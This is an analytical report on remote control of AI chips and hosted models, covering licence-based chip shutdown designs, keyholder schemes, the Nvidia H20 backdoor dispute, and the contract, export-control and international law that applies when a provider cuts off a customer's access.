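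Firmware that checks licences could fail as CrowdStrike's update did, by stopping a chip before it can receive a repair. Data-centre staff could reach thousands of chips in one building, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to fix laptops and airport screens in many places. But the update hit fewer than 1% of Windows machines because most don't run CrowdStrike's software, while a compulsory licence check would run on every new AI chip.

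The usual safeguard is to send an update to a small group first and wait. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after the crash. However, if an update fixes a security hole, a staged release leaves most chips vulnerable for longer.

Building the check into the hardware avoids bad updates but makes design mistakes permanent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a flaw in AI chips' security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. It also finds that most high-performance chips, including AI chips, appear to have been designed without practices such as outside testing by leading security experts.

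The thousands of blocks in Petrie's design could also make chips less reliable. The design is hard to defeat because an attacker must disable most of the blocks without damaging the chip, but the chip also depends on them to work properly. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, about 1% of chips would have a failed block within a year. A design that tolerated a few dead blocks would be more reliable but easier to attack.

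One case of deliberate mass revocation involved web certificates, the small signed files that let a browser confirm that a website is genuine. In February 2020 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that issues them, discovered that a bug had affected about three million certificates, 2.6% of those in use. Industry rules gave it five days to revoke them all. It revoked about 1.7 million and let the deadline pass for the rest, because revoking those would have broken websites still in use.

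DigiCert, a commercial issuer, had to revoke 83,267 certificates within 24 hours in July 2024 because it had made a mistake when checking who controlled the websites. It gave some operators of critical infrastructure several more days. In both cases the issuer had a clear rule and the technical means to follow it, but hesitated to hurt users who had done nothing wrong.

A chip regulator would probably hesitate more over a revocation than a certificate authority does. A website whose certificate is revoked can usually get a new one in minutes, from a competing authority if necessary, but a chip would accept licences only from its own regulator.

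### When a hospital and a training cluster lose contact

Suppose a hospital uses 16 AI chips to read scans, and a company uses 10,000 to train models. A cyberattack takes the licensing authority offline, so neither can renew its licences.

If the chips fail closed, both sites stop when their budgets run out. The hospital's doctors then have to read every scan without help, which could delay an urgent diagnosis. If the chips fail open, the hospital's system keeps running, but the company can train whatever it likes until the authority returns. Any owner could also escape a fail-open system without waiting for a cyberattack, simply by disconnecting, because a chip has no reliable way to distinguish an outage at the authority from an unplugged cable.

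Web browsers had this weakness. If a browser couldn't reach the server that listed revoked certificates, it usually loaded the page anyway, and an attacker impersonating a website could often also block that server. The industry now relies more on expiry. In March 2026 it cut the maximum life of a new certificate from 398 days to 200, and it plans to reach 47 days by March 2029.

A *grace period* is a compromise that lets chips run for a limited time after they lose contact. It works better if the limit is an amount of computation rather than a number of days. Suppose the authority will tolerate 10^23 unlicensed operations by any one owner, or 1% of the training ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues mentioned. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

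Hospital: 10^23 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 15.6 million seconds, or 181 days

Training cluster: 10^23 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours

The hospital can keep working through almost any outage, while the company can do very little during one. But the company could cheat by registering its chips to 625 fake clinics with 16 chips each, so the authority would have to check who really owned them. The generous limit would also let a small owner who had broken the rules carry on for six months.

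A power cut could end the grace period early. In Petrie's hardware design, every block's allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power. Each licence works only with a random number that the block has generated, so the hospital probably couldn't store spare licences. A storm that cut off both electricity and the internet would stop the hospital's chips until the hospital regained contact, even if its own generator was running.

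### Several keyholders

A single keyholder can be robbed, bribed or threatened. Petrie therefore suggests giving keys to several independent parties and requiring some of them to act together. In a *3-of-5* scheme, for example, a licence needs signatures from any three of the five keyholders.

Suppose each key has a 5% chance of theft in a given year, and each keyholder has a 10% chance of being unavailable when a licence is due. If these events are independent, the chance that a thief gets exactly three keys is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.11%, because there are ten ways to choose three keys from five. Adding the chances of four and five thefts gives a 0.12% chance that a thief gets at least three. The same method produces the other figures.

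| Signatures needed | A thief can issue licences | Too few keyholders are available | Refusals that block a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% | 1 |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% | 1 |

The 3-of-5 scheme protects against both theft and absence better than a single keyholder does. Requiring all five keyholders makes theft almost impossible, but it leaves the owner without a licence 40% of the time and lets any one keyholder cut the owner off by refusing. These figures are too optimistic if the keyholders share a weakness. For example, if all five bought the same secure hardware, one flaw could expose every key.

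Ansari rates a related idea, in which several parties must approve each training run, as "speculative". No prototype exists, and nobody has settled what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. Shared control of a key is much better established. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, needs at least three of seven keyholders to use the system's most important key. In February 2020, a signing ceremony was delayed four days because a safe wouldn't open and a locksmith had to drill it. Internet users didn't notice, because ICANN prepares the signatures well in advance.

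Shared approval is more practical for rare decisions, such as refusing all further licences to a large owner, than for routine licensing. ICANN holds only about four key-signing ceremonies a year, and people can't approve 23,000 licences a second. They would have to authorise servers to do it, and attackers could target those servers too.

### Delays, public logs and exemptions

Like a cure period, a delay between an order and its effect gives people time to discover a mistake, and it may also expose a forgery or a rogue employee. But during a three-day delay, the 10,000-chip cluster could perform about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the training ceiling. A regulator might therefore skip the delay in an emergency, but an attacker would then claim an emergency to avoid the delay.

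When a regulator refuses to renew an expiring licence, the chips can keep running until the licence's remaining budget runs out. This delay helps the owner only if the regulator announces the refusal straight away. Otherwise, the owner may not learn of it until the chips stop.

Public logs make secret misuse easier to detect. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, and issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates, some of which went unnoticed for weeks. Google then developed public certificate logs, and since 2018 its Chrome browser has required new certificates to be logged. A similar log for chips could reveal licences that the regulator never meant to issue, or a cut-off that nobody had approved.

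However, somebody has to read the log, and the chips may already have stopped by then. The log could also show competitors how many chips a company has and when it uses them. Coded identities would hide some of this but would make it harder for outsiders to spot favouritism.

DigiNotar's collapse also shows why operators of critical services ask for exemptions. The Dutch government used DigiNotar's certificates, so it asked Microsoft to postpone the update that would end trust in the company. Microsoft delayed the update in the Netherlands by a week, which kept public services running but left Dutch users exposed to forged certificates for longer.

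Exempting hospitals' chips would involve a similar trade-off, and exempt chips would be especially attractive to thieves. It's also hard to define which chips should qualify, because many hospitals rent computing power from cloud companies that also serve other customers. The regulator would need to agree on the list of exempt chips before an emergency, whereas DigiCert had to consider requests for more time while its deadline was running.

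### The dispute over the H20

In April 2025, the US government blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export controls. It allowed them again in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and submit documents (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). A *backdoor* is a hidden way round a system's normal security.

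Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reported that the regulator invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature". It also noted that members of Congress wanted exported chips to carry tracking features.

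That concern had some basis, since Reuters had reported that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, as well as to track them. But proposals for future chips are not evidence about the H20. The claim that shutdown technology is mature also conflicts with the low grade Ansari gave off-switches. The claim about location tracking was more accurate.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On 5 August it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which said that building in such features would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security uses several layers so that no one weakness can bring down a system, but a kill switch would be a single point of failure that the owner couldn't remove. Nvidia compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The Austin case suggests the comparison is fair.

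Nvidia also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Its best-known flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze found in 1994, let users keep the encryption while evading the government's access. This example is less helpful to Nvidia because it suggests that owners might defeat a built-in control, not that hackers might use the control against them.

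Nvidia added that its GPUs are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. The Chip Security Act covers a narrower range of chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a draft of the Act excluded consumer hardware and devices outside data centres. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the required mechanisms wouldn't cover chips exported for purposes other than AI.

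On the day Nvidia issued its longer denial, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking, according to the Taipei Times (2025). A week later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Beijing had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. China also wants to promote its own chips, so it's hard to say how much of the reason was security.

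### What supporters of chip controls reply

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it doesn't want kill switches either. It argues that a location check isn't a backdoor, because the software would be open about its purpose and under the owner's control. It adds that the check couldn't slow a chip down or reveal what it was computing, and would need no new hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also says that such checks require neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. It suggests that Nvidia mainly worries that tracking could damage overseas customers' trust, even if it were technically harmless.

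This is a good defence of location checks, although an owner who controls the software may be able to switch them off. It doesn't answer Nvidia's objection to chips that somebody else can disable. Petrie's design is more relevant to that objection. It requires the system to avoid blocking legitimate users, and it uses expiring licences instead of a broadcast off command, which changes what an attacker can do.

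| Event | Broadcast off command | Expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the key | The thief can stop every connected chip | The thief can keep any chip running |
| An attacker disables the authority | Chips keep running | Chips stop as their budgets run out |
| The owner disconnects the chips | Chips keep running | Chips stop as their budgets run out |

Nvidia's warning about hackers applies most strongly to the off command. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers got into the management network of Viasat, a satellite internet company, and sent valid but destructive commands that disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems across Europe. Viasat shipped almost 30,000 replacements. Attackers could misuse an off command for AI chips in a similar way, though the effects of a well-designed one would be easier to reverse.

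With expiring licences, an attacker who wanted to stop the chips would have to keep the authority out of action until the owners' licences ran out. That is much harder, though the British Library's eleven-week outage shows that it is possible if the licences are short. The attacker could also try to corrupt the authority's records so that it refused to renew honest owners' licences, but those owners would have some time to object.

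*Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a milder arrangement, in which the licensing authority can see how chips are used but can't veto their use. This would protect owners from a hostile or coerced authority, but it would remove the remote cut-off.

The Chinese regulator's concern leads to a different preference, for an off command over a licence requirement, because it distrusts the party that would hold the key. A data centre in Shanghai could block an American off command by disconnecting its chips from the internet, but that wouldn't help if the chips needed American licences to run.

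## Legal risks of cutting access off

A cut-off can work as designed and still be unlawful. If a provider had no right to withdraw access, it may have to pay damages, or a court may order it to restore the service. A government that orders a cut-off is much harder to sue, so a company that did nothing wrong often bears the loss.

### When withdrawing access is a breach

A provider that stops supplying what it promised breaks the contract unless the contract or the general law excuses it. The customer's simplest argument is that no trigger occurred. But under the standard contracts that require only a reasonable belief that one did, the customer has to show that the provider investigated badly, which is hard to do from outside.

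A provider with a good reason to terminate can still breach the contract by skipping a required step, such as by terminating on day 10 when the customer has 30 days to cure its own breach. The damages may be small if the customer wouldn't have fixed the problem anyway.

A customer that loses access can also argue bad faith, but that argument is less reliable. American courts read a duty of good faith into every contract but rarely let it override an express right. English courts don't let a party use a contractual discretion irrationally or for an improper purpose, a rule the UK Supreme Court explained in *Braganza v BP Shipping* in 2015, but they have generally refused to apply it to a simple right to terminate. A cloud company that invoked a safety clause only to free up chips for its own models would probably be in breach, but it could end the contract for the same reason under an ordinary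 90-day exit clause.

The words "sole discretion" further weaken the customer's position. Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026) discusses this wording in compute contracts that require the provider's consent when the customer gets a new owner. The provider may ask for concessions in return for consent, and the customer may have little leverage.

English and American courts ask whether the customer's breach was serious enough to justify ending the contract. Neither legal system has a general rule that the response to a breach must be proportionate. German law comes closer to one. It lets a party end a long-term contract immediately for an important reason, but if the reason is a breach, the party must normally first give a warning or a deadline for fixing it.

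In one English case, a supplier that was owed money lost in court because it locked its customer's system. Rubicon sold United Paints a computer system for about £57,000 in 1988. While £8,749, about 15% of the price, was still unpaid, someone from Rubicon installed a *time lock*, a device that could stop the system from working, and Rubicon activated it in June 1989. Pinsent Masons' *Rubicon Computer Systems Limited v United Paints Limited* records that Rubicon waited seven weeks to tell its customer what it had done. The Court of Appeal held that the lock was a serious enough breach for United Paints to end the contract and recover the money it had paid.

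### Disabling a customer's software

Rubicon's lock was *electronic self-help*, which means disabling a customer's software or equipment remotely without first going to court. The best-known American dispute over it was between the cosmetics company Revlon and Logisticon, a small Californian firm that Revlon had hired to write software for two warehouses. Revlon complained that the software never worked properly, and on 9 October 1990 it told Logisticon that it wanted to cancel the $1.2 million contract and would withhold further payments. Early one morning a week later, Logisticon disabled the software. According to the lawsuit described in The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990), two distribution centres closed for three days and Revlon sent hundreds of workers home.

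Logisticon's president said his small company had no other remedies left. Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* put the disputed bill at $180,000 and the delayed goods at as much as $60 million. Gitter (1993), in *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors*, gives a figure of $20 million for the goods, which is still 111 times the bill, although they were delayed rather than lost. The two companies settled on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Logisticon had acted lawfully.

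A federal court in Minnesota ruled on remote deactivation of software in *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement Co.* in 1991. ADP had licensed software to Farrell, a farm-equipment dealer that fell behind on its payments. In June 1987 ADP warned Farrell that it would end its services on 8 July. It deactivated the software that day and reactivated it when Farrell paid, according to Quimbee's *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement Co*. A leasing company affiliated with ADP later sued Farrell and another dealer for unpaid rent on their hardware. The dealers counterclaimed that the deactivations were illegal under a federal racketeering law. The court found that the contract authorised ADP to access the system and deactivate the software, as Gitter explains.

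ADP could rely on a contract term, named a date in advance and restored the service once it was paid. Logisticon gave no warning, and the customer disputed that it owed anything. Without a clear contract term, a supplier that cuts off access might also break federal computer-crime law. Gitter argues that a company with permission to log in for development and testing exceeds that permission if it logs in to disable the software. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in 2021 by reading "exceeds authorized access" narrowly, but another part of the same law prohibits deliberately damaging a computer without authorisation.

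Older law on repossession offers customers little help. A lender that takes back a car must not *breach the peace*, for example by threatening the driver. Gitter points out that the rule exists to prevent violence, which is unlikely when the lender and the borrower never meet. Cohen (1998) writes in *Copyright and The Jurisprudence of Self-Help* that it is fairly easy to tell whether a customer has paid, but deciding whether it has broken other terms may raise difficult questions of fact or law. This problem matters more for AI, because most of a provider's usage policy consists of such terms.

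The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law for American states, tried to set rules for self-help. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted it. Section 816 of the model text required the customer's separate consent and 15 days' notice, according to Wiggin and Dana's *The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*. The Association of Corporate Counsel objected that 15 days would often be too short for the notice to reach the right lawyer and for that lawyer to understand the dispute, hire local counsel, file papers and get a hearing. The drafters banned electronic self-help in the model text in 2002.

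Virginia still allows it, on stricter terms than the original model. Under the Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help*:

- The customer must agree to the self-help term separately. Accepting the whole contract isn't enough.
- The supplier must give a named person 45 days' notice, describe the alleged breach and say whom to contact about it.
- The supplier can't use self-help in mass-market transactions, or when it has reason to know that substantial harm to public health or safety will result.
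- If the supplier breaks these rules, the customer can claim its direct losses. In some circumstances, such as when the supplier gave no notice, it can also claim knock-on losses that the contract excludes.

A customer can't sign away these protections before a breach. They apply when a supplier cancels a licence and disables a copy of the software, but most AI customers don't have a copy. The Code of Virginia's *Discontinuing access* (2000) lets a company that provides access to its own system end that access for a material breach or whenever the agreement allows. The Code of Virginia's *Cancellation* also lets the company cancel rights of access without notice.

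Software that stops automatically, whether or not there has been a breach, isn't subject to UCITA's self-help rules either, as LegalFix's *Electronic regulation of performance* shows. An expiring chip licence works in much the same way, although UCITA was written with software in mind.

The law on sold chips is less developed. In Rubicon's case, the Court of Appeal relied on the Sale of Goods Act, which entitles a buyer to "quiet possession" of the goods. Pinsent Masons criticised this reasoning because the time lock interfered with the customer's use of the computer but not its possession. If the court was right, a company that sold an AI chip under English law and later disabled it could face the same claim, unless perhaps it had disclosed the restriction before the sale.

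Lenders could also disable chips that a data centre had bought on credit. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted in some form, lets a lender repossess goods without going to court. According to The ALI Adviser, the American Law Institute's blog, neither Article 9 nor the law of most states addresses remote disabling. A lender could still point to wording in Article 9, quoted by Gitter, that allows lenders to "render equipment unusable" without removing it.

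### Parler and Nayara

AWS hosted Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. On 9 January 2021, three days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend its service in about a day because Parler wasn't controlling posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued on 11 January and asked a federal court to make AWS restore the service. It claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter to suppress a competitor, broken the contract and interfered with Parler's business.

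According to the court's order in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc.*, published by FindLaw, Parler's contract with AWS allowed 30 days to cure a material breach. But the next clause let AWS terminate immediately if it had the right to suspend, which it had whenever Parler was in breach. Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence and didn't deny breaking AWS's rules. It also had no evidence that AWS and Twitter had conspired, and AWS wasn't yet hosting Twitter's main service.

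The judge refused the order on 21 January. Parler said it faced extinction, which can count as irreparable harm, but it had conceded that damages could make up for much of the loss. The judge also thought that making AWS host violent content so soon after the riot would be against the public interest. Parler came back online with another host in February, dropped the federal case in March and sued in a state court. The January ruling was preliminary and didn't settle who had broken the contract.

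An English company called Blade also failed to get an urgent order after its former software supplier, R&R, locked it out remotely in a dispute over money. Blade kept its data on its own server but couldn't read it without R&R's program. Pinsent Masons reports that the High Court wasn't persuaded that refusing the order risked enough additional injustice to justify granting it.

An AI customer might do better, especially if it denied breaking any rule. It could also argue that money wouldn't repair the damage, because Mayer Brown observes that a company that loses reserved AI chips may be unable to replace them on similar terms within a reasonable time.

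The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, on 18 July 2025. The Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara's refinery. Because of the sanctions, Microsoft's Indian subsidiary suspended Nayara's services, including email and cloud access. *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* (Thyagarajan, 2025) reports that Nayara complained it couldn't reach its own data even though it had paid for its licences. Under India's arbitration law, the company asked the Delhi High Court for a temporary order restoring the services.

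The court notified Microsoft of the case on 28 July. Two days later, the judge learned that Microsoft had restored the services, and Nayara withdrew its petition with permission to return to court if it had further trouble. The judge therefore did not rule on whether Microsoft had broken the contract.

The German software company SAP was slower to give way. On 24 July 2025 its Indian subsidiary told Nayara it could no longer provide support because of the sanctions. Nayara said it couldn't issue invoices without an update for new Indian tax rules. SAP replied that it had not released such an update to anyone, and that its officials could end up in a German jail if it resumed support, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*.

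In *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr*, Nayara argued that EU sanctions didn't apply to a contract between two Indian companies for services in India. SAP relied on a clause that removed its liability if export laws, including those of the EU and Germany, forced it to suspend support. The judge, Amit Bansal, refused an immediate order on 23 September 2025 because he wanted SAP's written reply first.

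Almost a year later, on 21 September 2026, the court ordered SAP's Indian subsidiary to restore the services immediately, according to Jha's *EU sanctions cannot override contracts*. Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) describes the finding of breach as prima facie, or based on a first view of the evidence. The order was also interim, according to Business Today's *Nayara Energy gets interim court relief* (2026), so SAP may still win the case.

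A foreign court could order an American AI company with subsidiaries abroad to restore access that the US government has prohibited. A contract clause about export laws may not protect the company in every country. Nayara got both services back, but it waited less than two weeks for Microsoft's and nearly 14 months for the order against SAP.

### Bankruptcy and the EU Data Act

Many contracts let the provider terminate if the customer becomes insolvent. In the United States, these clauses are generally unenforceable once the customer files for bankruptcy, and the provider needs the court's permission to cut off access. An AI start-up could therefore keep its rented chips while it reorganised. It would have to pay for what it used and, to keep the contract permanently, make up the payments it had missed. Exceptions include some licences of intellectual property, so a customer with a licensed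 model may have less protection than one with rented chips.

Since 2020 the UK has had a similar rule for most suppliers. Once a customer enters insolvency proceedings, the rule also stops a supplier from terminating for an earlier breach that it hadn't already acted on. This protects struggling companies, but it gives a provider a reason to terminate early when a customer that has broken the provider's rules looks short of money.

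If the provider goes bankrupt, American law lets customers keep using intellectual property they have licensed. But the law doesn't require the company to keep running its servers, so it is of little use to customers of a hosted model.

The EU Data Act also restricts unfair terms about data that one business imposes on another without real negotiation. A term is presumed unfair if it lets the stronger party end the contract at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds, or stops the other party from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable time after the contract ends. An imposed term also can't exempt a company from liability for deliberate acts or gross negligence. From 12 January 2027, cloud companies may no longer charge customers for switching to a competitor.

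These rules concern data, so they would help a company that can't retrieve its training files more than one that has only lost access to a chatbot. A provider would also argue that a suspected security breach is a serious ground for acting quickly.

### Who pays when a government gives the order

A provider that cuts off a customer because of a government order usually has a good defence. Many contracts contain a compliance-with-law clause like SAP's. Without one, American sales law still excuses a seller that follows a government order in good faith, even if the order later proves invalid. General contract law has a similar principle.

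A *force majeure* clause excuses a party when an event outside its control stops it from performing. The clause doesn't necessarily excuse the customer from paying, so the contract also needs a refund term.

The provider's defence is weaker if the provider did more than the order required. An American customer that lost access in June could argue that the order never prohibited Anthropic from serving it. Anthropic could reply that it had neither the time nor the means to separate Americans from foreigners. A clause covering any step reasonably necessary to comply would protect Anthropic better than one covering only what the law prohibited.

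Fault could matter too, because an event generally doesn't excuse a party that caused it. A customer could cite the administration's disputed complaint that Anthropic didn't take its warnings seriously, but the customer would have trouble getting evidence of Anthropic's private conversations with officials.

The sums are an obstacle in any case. Suppose a company had paid $120,000 for a year's access to Fable 5 alone. Its refund for the 19 days in June would be:

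$120,000 × 19 ÷ 365 ≈ $6,200

A company that loses access could easily spend more on a lawsuit than it would recover. Delayed work may have cost it much more, but standard contracts generally exclude liability for such losses.

Customers are unlikely to recover the money from the government either. In 1918 the US government took over a steel company's entire output for the war, so a customer called Omnia couldn't get the steel it had a contract to buy cheaply. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had frustrated the contract without taking it.

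Such an order can also impose legal duties on customers. If an American bank has built a restricted model into its software, the bank may be making an export when a foreign employee uses that software. Greenberg Traurig advised customers in June to consider keeping records of when they suspended access and which substitute they used. Those records would also help a customer prove its losses. The firm added that customers might need to check a substitute against their own policies and promises to clients before switching.

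Checking people's nationality is also risky. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks discriminated against some immigrant workers. An AI company that demanded extra documents from everyone who seemed foreign could face a similar complaint.

### Challenging an export order in court

The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets American courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or unlawful. In March 2021, for example, a judge used it to block the Defense Department from listing the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, partly because the department's evidence was thin. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from this kind of review, so a company can't make the same argument against an export order.

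It can still argue that officials exceeded the power Congress gave them or violated the Constitution. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 1992 in *United States v. Bozarov*, which concerned an earlier export law with a similar exemption. But in 2025 the Supreme Court held that when ordinary review isn't available, claims that an agency exceeded its power are only for extreme cases, such as when the agency defies a specific prohibition in a statute.

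Anthropic might have had such an argument in June. The order relied partly on the Commerce Department's power over emerging technologies, which the government is supposed to identify through an interagency process that includes public comment. Commerce can impose interim controls by private letter, but only on technologies the government has already identified. The June order had no interagency review, so the letter may have exceeded this power if no earlier identification covered the models. The government would answer that it had other grounds, including the rule on military intelligence, although that rule doesn't cover every country.

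Anthropic could also bring a due process claim. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court held that Ralls should have had notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. Anthropic could argue that it received very little of this before the June order. But Ralls already owned the wind farms, whereas the Supreme Court has held since 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Anthropic would have a better case over its American customers and its own staff.

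Free speech claims are less predictable. In 2000, a federal appeals court hearing a challenge to encryption export controls held that computer source code can be protected speech. Courts haven't settled whether that protection extends to a model's weights or its answers.

A company could also claim that officials were punishing it for its opinions. Just Security reports speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Defense Department. Such retaliation would violate the First Amendment, but the company would need evidence of the officials' motives, and a private letter provides little.

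The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Just Security contrasted it with the administration's earlier opposition to controls on AI models. It suggested that Commerce could end the speculation about its motives by publishing guidance on the threat and what a company must do about it. Without broader safety rules, though, the department might have no alternative to secret, one-off directives.

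A company could ignore an order and raise these arguments in its defence if prosecutors charged it. Few executives would risk this, because a wilful violation carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. Anthropic negotiated instead, which restored access to its models faster than most lawsuits would have.

### Limits in international law

A foreign government can complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally prohibit restrictions on exporting goods such as chips. Hosted models are more likely to count as services, and a country's duties on services depend largely on the commitments it has made.

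Both sets of rules have security exceptions. A country may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including supplying a military and "war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel rejected Russia's argument that each country could decide for itself whether the exception applied. It held that a panel can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure has a plausible connection with it. The panel still accepted Russia's defence for blocking Ukrainian goods in transit.

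The United States rejects this kind of review. In December 2022 it lost several cases over steel and aluminium tariffs and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has lacked enough members to hear new appeals since 2019. The rulings therefore have no legal force. China began a WTO complaint against American chip controls the same month, and if the United States lost, it could appeal in the same way to block the ruling. Only governments can bring WTO cases, so a data centre operator in Johor would first have to persuade Malaysia to act, and it would receive no damages even if Malaysia won.

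Investment treaties let foreign companies bring claims themselves, usually before an arbitration tribunal, but protect them only in countries where they have invested. If American pressure led Malaysia to close a Singaporean company's data centre, the company might have a claim against Malaysia, but it would have none against the United States because its investment isn't there.

A tribunal may accept only part of a security argument. In 2011 India cancelled a contract that gave Devas, a start-up with foreign shareholders, the use of satellite capacity, partly because it wanted the radio spectrum for its armed forces. In 2016 a tribunal accepted the security argument for 60% of the spectrum and held India liable for the other 40%. The shareholders have struggled to collect the compensation, and Indian courts later found that Devas had obtained the contract by fraud.

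The law of *countermeasures* applies when one state breaks an obligation to another because the other broke one first. Suppose the United States had promised by treaty to supply chips to a country that promised not to train models above a certain size. If the country broke its promise, the United States could withhold the chips to bring it back into compliance, but not to punish it. The United States would first have to ask the country to comply and, unless the matter was urgent, offer to negotiate. The response would have to be proportionate, temporary and as reversible as possible, and it would have to respect fundamental human rights.

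Pausing licence renewals for a few data centres would meet these conditions more easily than permanently destroying the chips in them. Shutting down chips that hospitals rely on would be hard to defend, even temporarily. A government that is wrong about the original breach has no excuse for its own breach, and this is a serious risk if it relies on ambiguous evidence from a chip's location check. It is also disputed whether countries that the original breach didn't injure may join in.

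Most chip sales today don't involve a treaty promise. A government that has never promised to supply chips can usually refuse to sell them without justifying the refusal as a countermeasure. If a treaty contains a snapback clause, the government can rely on the clause instead of claiming a countermeasure, provided it follows the clause's procedure.

### A worked case under Virginia law

Suppose a hospital group in Kenya pays an American company $400,000 a year for a hosted model that drafts reports on scans. Their negotiated contract, governed by Virginia law, lets the provider suspend access if it "reasonably believes" the group is misusing the model. The contract caps liability at 12 months' fees and excludes lost profits.

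One night the group runs 200,000 old scans through the model to check for missed tumours. The provider's software wrongly flags this as an attempt to copy the model's abilities and suspends the account early the next morning. The group sends a full explanation with its logs by the end of day 2, but nobody at the provider reads it for a week, and access returns at the end of day 9. By then the group has spent $180,000 on outside radiologists and lost $600,000 from cancelled appointments.

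The contract is an "access contract" under the Code of Virginia's *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2000) because it gives the group electronic access to somebody else's system. A party breaches such a contract if it fails to perform on time without a legal excuse, according to the code's *Breach of contract; material breach*. The group hasn't committed a material breach, so the provider's only excuse is the suspension clause.

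The provider would argue that its belief was reasonable because the traffic looked like copying. It might add that the group should have warned it about such a large job. The group's lawyers would ask how often the software is wrong, since even accurate software can raise mostly false alarms. They would also ask why nobody phoned a hospital before cutting it off.

A judge could reasonably excuse the first two days of the cutoff but not the other seven. Once the provider had the explanation, its belief was reasonable only if it had some answer to that explanation, which it hadn't read. The group could also argue that the provider failed to perform in good faith by ignoring the explanation.

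The group's claim for its direct losses would depend on how many days the judge counted:

| | All nine days | Last seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for the lost service | $9,900 | $7,700 |
| Outside radiologists | $180,000 | $140,000 |
| Total | $189,900 | $147,700 |

Both totals are below the $400,000 cap. The provider would argue that radiologists cost far more than a drafting tool and aren't a fair substitute. If the group had refused another model the provider offered, the provider would also argue that the group could have avoided much of the cost. The group probably can't recover the $600,000, because the Code of Virginia's *Contractual modification of remedy* generally lets parties limit damages. A patient whose diagnosis came too late might sue in Kenya, where the contract's limits wouldn't bind someone who had never signed it.

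The group could also ask a court for an urgent order restoring access. It would have a better case than Parler because it denies any breach, money can't undo a late diagnosis, and the public interest favours keeping a hospital running. But the Parler ruling came ten days after the lawsuit began, and this suspension lasted nine. A judge can grant a temporary order within a day or two, but the group would need lawyers in Virginia who could act that quickly. The provider would probably restore access as soon as it learned of the lawsuit, as Microsoft did in Delhi, and the two sides would then agree a settlement for the radiologists' bills.

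The law would treat the provider more harshly if the model had run on the hospitals' own servers and the provider had cancelled the licence and disabled the copy remotely. The provider would have needed separate consent and 45 days' notice, and it couldn't have used this kind of self-help at all if it had reason to know that doing so would substantially harm public health. The group could then claim the $600,000 despite the exclusion of lost profits, although the provider might argue that the cap still applied.

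## Dependence and sovereignty

A right to revoke access to an AI model can give the provider, or the provider's government, considerable leverage even if neither ever exercises it. The leverage depends on how long the customer would need to replace the model. A Spanish bank that could replace an American model over a weekend would have little reason to fear losing it, but if a replacement would take a year, the bank might do a good deal to keep its supplier happy, and so might the Spanish government.

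### What a threat is worth

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a country gains power over its trading partners by being able to interrupt trade. The harder that trade is for them to replace, the more power the country has.

Suppose a bank uses a hosted model to process loan applications. Losing the model without warning would cost it €40 million before a replacement worked properly. The US government makes a demand, and the bank thinks refusing carries a 25% chance of a cut-off. The expected cost of refusing is 0.25 × €40 million, or €10 million, so the bank should accept any demand that would cost it less.

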